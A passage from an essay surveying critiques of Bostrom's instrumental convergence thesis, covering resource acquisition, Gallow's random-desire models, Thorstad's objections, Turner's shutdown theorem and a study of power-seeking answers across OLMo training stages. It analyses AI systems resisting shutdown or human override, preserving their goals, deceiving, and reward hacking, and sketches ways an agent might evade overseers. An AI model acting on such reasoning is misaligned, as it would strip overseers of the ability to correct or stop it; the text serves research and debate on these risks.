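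An agent may also be unsure whether other superintelligences exist. Bostrom admits that this raises strategic problems we don't fully understand, and that these may require important qualifications to his examples. The agent might, for instance, be living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its best course of action would then depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in. If it suspected that the simulation was a test of whether it would seize every resource it could, it might have a good reason to hold back.

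Some goals rule out expansion, such as keeping one's activities inside the solar system or using as few resources as possible. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have either goal, and developers might well choose one of them as a precaution. The instrumental convergence thesis allows for such exceptions because it covers only "a wide range" of goals, but they make it less useful for predicting what real machines will do. If developers usually built in such limits, most actual superintelligences could be exceptions, even if goals that favour expansion were far more common among possible goals.

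But the limit has to apply to the agent's own conduct. An agent that cares only about the Moon might still build defences in the asteroid belt, for the reason Bostrom gives about the home planet. An agent that wants nature to stay unspoiled everywhere might even expand to stop others from spoiling it.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin has a more general objection, which doesn't rely on finding a few unusual goals. He reconstructs the argument about resources as two premises and a conclusion:

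1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Trying to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

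Sharadin accepts the first premise and agrees that the conclusion follows from the two premises. He also agrees that such a reason would be dangerous, because the agent might deprive humans of resources. He rejects the second premise, arguing that no existing account of what it means to "promote" a goal makes it true.

The most natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be on some baseline. Philosophers have proposed several baselines, and Sharadin uses an academic called Artie to show what is wrong with them. One baseline is doing nothing. If Artie will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing ought to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Another baseline is what would happen if the action weren't taken. Suppose Artie can secure the job by writing to either the chair or the dean, and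 would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then doesn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees success, because he would have got the job anyway.

A third baseline is the chance of success just before the action. Artie now wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is 88% likely to choose the first plan, 10% likely to choose the second and 2% likely to choose the third. His overall chance beforehand is therefore

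0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

Publishing sporadically would reduce this to 75%, so it would count as setting his goal back, although it is far better than not publishing at all.

Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative to an action. Doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if it gives the goal a better chance than the other would. Publishing sporadically rather than not at all promotes getting tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

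This changes what the argument about resources can prove. For almost any goal Brett has, eating people is more likely to help him achieve it than eating poison. That gives him a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but his neighbours should worry only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could even prevent an agent from facing that choice by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

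The comparison relevant to danger is between extreme and moderate resources, and Sharadin thinks the second premise is false for that comparison. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming a billionaire. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise separates the claim that many agents would seek power from the claim that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity.

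Sharadin also considers an account based on fit, according to which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, counting a grain promotes it, but acquiring a fleet of ships does not, because ships are not part of the goal. This account blocks the second premise, but it would also block almost any argument about means. Buying flour promotes the goal of baking a cake, even though it doesn't make the world more like one in which you have baked a cake. Defenders of the account usually allow that raising the chance of success can also promote a goal, but Sharadin points out that this brings back the problem of what to compare that chance with. His objection therefore rests mainly on the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

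### Gathering and working at the same time

The gum buyer's goal is easy to complete, but most of Bostrom's examples are open-ended, like calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that *having* extreme resources might help with an open-ended goal without making it worthwhile to *pursue* them, because pursuing them is harder than pursuing a moderate amount and failure could be more devastating. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them.

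This reply works best when an agent must choose between gathering resources and working on its goal, but an AI might be able to do both. For example, an AI could calculate digits of pi while a copy of it, running on otherwise idle hardware, builds more computers. If the building is safe and never interrupts the calculation, continuing to build will produce more digits than stopping at a moderate number of computers. So even on Sharadin's account, acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes this AI's goal.

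*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* contains a more general result. It treats each position an agent could be in as a set of lotteries, each of which gives the probability of every possible outcome. Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility can move to a position that keeps all its present lotteries and adds at least one more. If we know nothing about its goals, we should think it more likely than not to move. If the new position extends the old set in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to prefer it and would accept some small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power might come close to extending an agent's options in this way.

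Sharadin's examples still hold given this result. A gum buyer who is already certain to get the gum gains nothing from extra options. If there is any doubt, more money might help very slightly, as another check helps the agent with 32 paperclips. But Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak, and a small drawback would outweigh them. For the person who wants to be middle class, getting rich removes the one outcome they want, so the new position doesn't keep all their old options.

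Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, but an agent with an open-ended goal can often accept a delay. Suppose the pi calculator produces a million digits a day and has to stop for ten days to double its speed. By day 20 it has produced as many digits as it would have without stopping, and it is ahead from then on. If it cares about the total over many years, it should stop for the upgrade, whereas an agent with an urgent task should not.

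Sharadin's objection is therefore weakest against the case Bostrom develops most fully, a singleton that can expand easily and always achieve its goal a little more fully. It is much stronger against the claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to seek extreme resources. To defend that claim, Bostrom would need to show that open-ended goals are common among superintelligent agents, and Sharadin finds no argument for this in Bostrom's work. Gallow models an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

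## From useful to pursued, and from pursued to dangerous

In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would help with most final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list, but he rejects the inference. He says that a billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is still very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

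Thorstad separates the same two claims and points out that several later writers define instrumental convergence as the first one alone. Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" obscures the difference. Saying that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to get resources could mean that resources would help it, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. The first claim is easier to defend, but we need the second to predict what the superintelligence will do.

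Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal. Some resource would raise this to 90%, but a failed attempt to get the resource would cut it to 20%, perhaps by provoking a rival. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth making when

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6,

so p must be more than about 57%. The resource would be just as useful to an agent with a lower p, but that agent should leave it alone.

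This helps explain why Bostrom ties his thesis to very capable agents. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts would lower its overall chance to 55% by trying, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would raise it to 86.5%. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at spotting useful means, and he expects the cost of acquiring resources to fall steeply as technology matures.

Gallow replies that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. Suppose the agent in the example dislikes making the attempt as much as losing 30 percentage points of its chance of achieving its goal. Even if the attempt succeeds 95% of the time, trying is then worth 56.5 points to the agent, so it does better not to try and to stay at 60. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the dislike, but it does make failure rarer whatever the agent wants, so Bostrom's appeal to capability still has some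 force.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow also tests the pursuit claim directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks what she is likely to choose. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could go. These "worlds" include her own choices, so she can care about how she gets something as well as whether she gets it.

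Gallow then draws the value Sia places on each world at random, under three conditions. First, we expect no world to suit Sia better than any other. Second, her value for each world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. Third, we can't learn anything about how much she values some worlds from how much she values others. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if every available act were equally likely.

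When Sia compares any two acts, even seizing a power station and gardening, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be chosen, but every act has some chance. In a choice among three, each has at least a 25% chance.

One advantage goes to acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to be middling. An act with a certain outcome depends on a single number, which is more likely to be extreme. It is therefore more likely to be the best act available, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia's values for worlds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about her expected utility for an act A has standard deviation

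σ × √(Σ P(world | A)²).

This equals σ for an act with one certain outcome and about 0.32σ for an act with ten equally likely outcomes. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this way have chances of 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect also gives little support to Bostrom's list. Sia may not be able to foresee what she would choose after improving her own mind, so cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance.

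Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. In his example, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or she can take on new desires that will make her choose *a*. That makes three possible worlds, and she can reach two of them by keeping her desires but only one by changing them. If her values for the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world has a one-third chance of being her favourite, so she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. Sia judges her future by her present desires in this example. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require this.

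The same reasoning produces a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she knows all the prizes in advance and values them independently, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait.

This bias need not lead an agent to try to stay alive, because it favours acts that *allow* for more choices, even if they make it less certain that she will live to face any. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, a randomly chosen Sia is, other things being equal, much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option.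 Yet anyone who sets out to play four rounds is more likely than not to die.

The game is artificial because staying alive safely brings no further decisions, whereas in ordinary life it usually brings many. Gallow accepts that the two biases may overlap in particular cases, but he argues that we have to know the situation before we can predict that Sia will protect herself. He concludes the same about cognitive enhancement, technology and resources, which leaves desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

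### Whether a random draw is a fair test

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that his models contain no acts like the ones Bostrom lists, which are meant to put an agent in a better position later. The commenter proposed a model in which an agent has a million turns to alter the world and can either make a million small changes or spend the first turn improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger ones. Even if any two complete sequences of moves are equally likely to suit a random set of desires, nearly all of the *best* sequences could begin with the improvement.

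Gallow replied that he didn't know what a random agent would do in this case. The agent would be more likely to choose the improvement if more plans begin with it, but less likely if those plans have less predictable results.

Much of this dispute depends on Gallow's third condition, that Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated. Under that condition, we could know that she loves a world with a thousand handmade paperclips without knowing whether she would like one with a thousand machine-made ones. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would value both worlds about equally, and would want the machine if it made more. Gallow has a reason for allowing stranger desires, since an agent devoted to calculating pi might prefer not to take time off for anything else. But most of the goals people discuss, including Bostrom's own examples, are about results that an agent could reach by many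 routes. Better means are useful for goals of that kind, but the orthogonality thesis does not establish that a superintelligence will have such a goal.

The random draw is also questionable, because the orthogonality thesis is only about what is *possible*, not how likely it is. A printing press can print any string of letters, but nobody expects the next book to be a random string. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, but he assumes a random draw for the sake of Bostrom's argument. If that assumption is wrong, we can't use his results to predict how real AIs will behave, nor can we use the claim that most *possible* goals would lead an AI to seek resources.

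*The Veto Variable* avoids the problem by making no assumption about how goals are distributed. It considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in letting humans correct it. If people can override the agent, and an override would set the goal back, that power lowers the goal's expected success. For example, if there is a 4% chance that humans will stop a pi calculator halfway through its work, its expected loss is 2% of its digits. An agent with a very different goal would face the same kind of loss, unless its goal depended on the welfare of the people who hold the override.

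The agent therefore has some reason to make an override less likely. It might attack the overseers, but it might also make itself indispensable, or behave so well that nobody wants to stop it. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each method. *The Veto Variable* concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Preventing an override may be useful to the agent without the agent pursuing it, and predicting whether it will requires some idea of its other options and how much it cares about them.

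### From seeking power to catastrophe

At the end of "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom argues that pursuing instrumental goals could make a superintelligence dangerous. One whose only final goal is to calculate pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

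Bostrom allows that people might arrange things so that promoting human welfare is the agent's best way to get more digits. But if the agent came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". He therefore warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence safe.

The warning is sound for an agent that cares only about digits, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such an agent, or how often destroying humanity would be its best plan. Bostrom states the wider conclusion cautiously in *Superintelligence*, writing in a passage Gallow quotes that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is the default outcome. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the conclusion as a claim about a "plausible" default.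 His reconstruction also includes a premise that the convergence thesis doesn't provide, namely that an emerging superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control.

Gallow thinks his three biases support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Sia might want to remove humans because they could change her desires or limit her future choices. But humans also give her decisions to make, and a plan to exterminate them might depend on how they respond, which would leave more to chance. Even if the biases favoured extermination over, say, gardening, extermination could still be very unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

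Thorstad argues that even the pursuit claim is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. The prediction needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to seek certain things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Far fewer people would rob a bank than would accept a salary, and fewer still want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AIs would lack such scruples or hold them too weakly to matter.

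One way to show this is to argue that developers will fail to give AIs the goals they intend. Thorstad reviews some small-scale failures. A simulated agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks errors of this size are not enough. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but a catastrophic AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

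He doubts that more capable systems would go so badly wrong, partly because language models already understand moral reasons well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence that the model recognises the objection, but weaker evidence about what would motivate a superintelligence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could understand the objection without caring about it.

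Thorstad examines the best-known attempt to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards. If one move leads to at least as many options as another, in a precise sense, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first move as favour the second. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. For example, if the highest reward is equally likely to land on any of eight final states, it lands on shutdown only one time in eight. Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour going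 there. Either developers could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The second answer is more believable, and it also undermines the argument about shutdown. Shuffling the values of someone who helps an old lady across the road might produce a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have turned out that way.

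Like Gallow's random draw, the theorem therefore doesn't describe how an AI acquires its goals. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict how AIs behave if those AIs will have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. This fits Bostrom's focus on a singleton, which would have the power to do almost anything it might want. Even so, the paper doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because training dangerous tendencies out of AIs may not be hard.

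### Following one model through its training

Experiments can examine goals and habits that models acquire through training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to learn from comparisons between better and worse ones. In the last phase, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it received rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. If training a model to pursue an objective encourages it to seek power, the effect might appear in this last phase.

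Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 tasks, which test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It must say how it would handle them and whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches". GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

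| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. In a larger model from the same family (32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion), the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

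The exact percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, its scores agreed with GPT-4o's on an average of 69% of them. Agreement was only 55% at the peak in the middle but 88% for the final version, so the low final figure is more reliable than the peak.

These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are much weaker evidence against Bostrom's thesis, which is about agents that have final goals and are very good at working out how to achieve them. A model with 7 billion parameters answering hypothetical questions may have neither the goals nor the skill. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that a reward for correct maths gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. The scores also don't show whether the model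 lost an inclination to deceive or just became less likely to express it.

A high score would be equally hard to interpret. The prompts give the model a goal and sometimes hint at devious ways to achieve it, so a model might produce a scheming answer because the prompt suggested one. A closer test of the pursuit claim would give capable agents long tasks with many different goals, along with a real chance to gain resources that nobody had mentioned, but only by giving something up. Researchers could then vary how much the agents had to give up and see how much each one would sacrifice for the resources.
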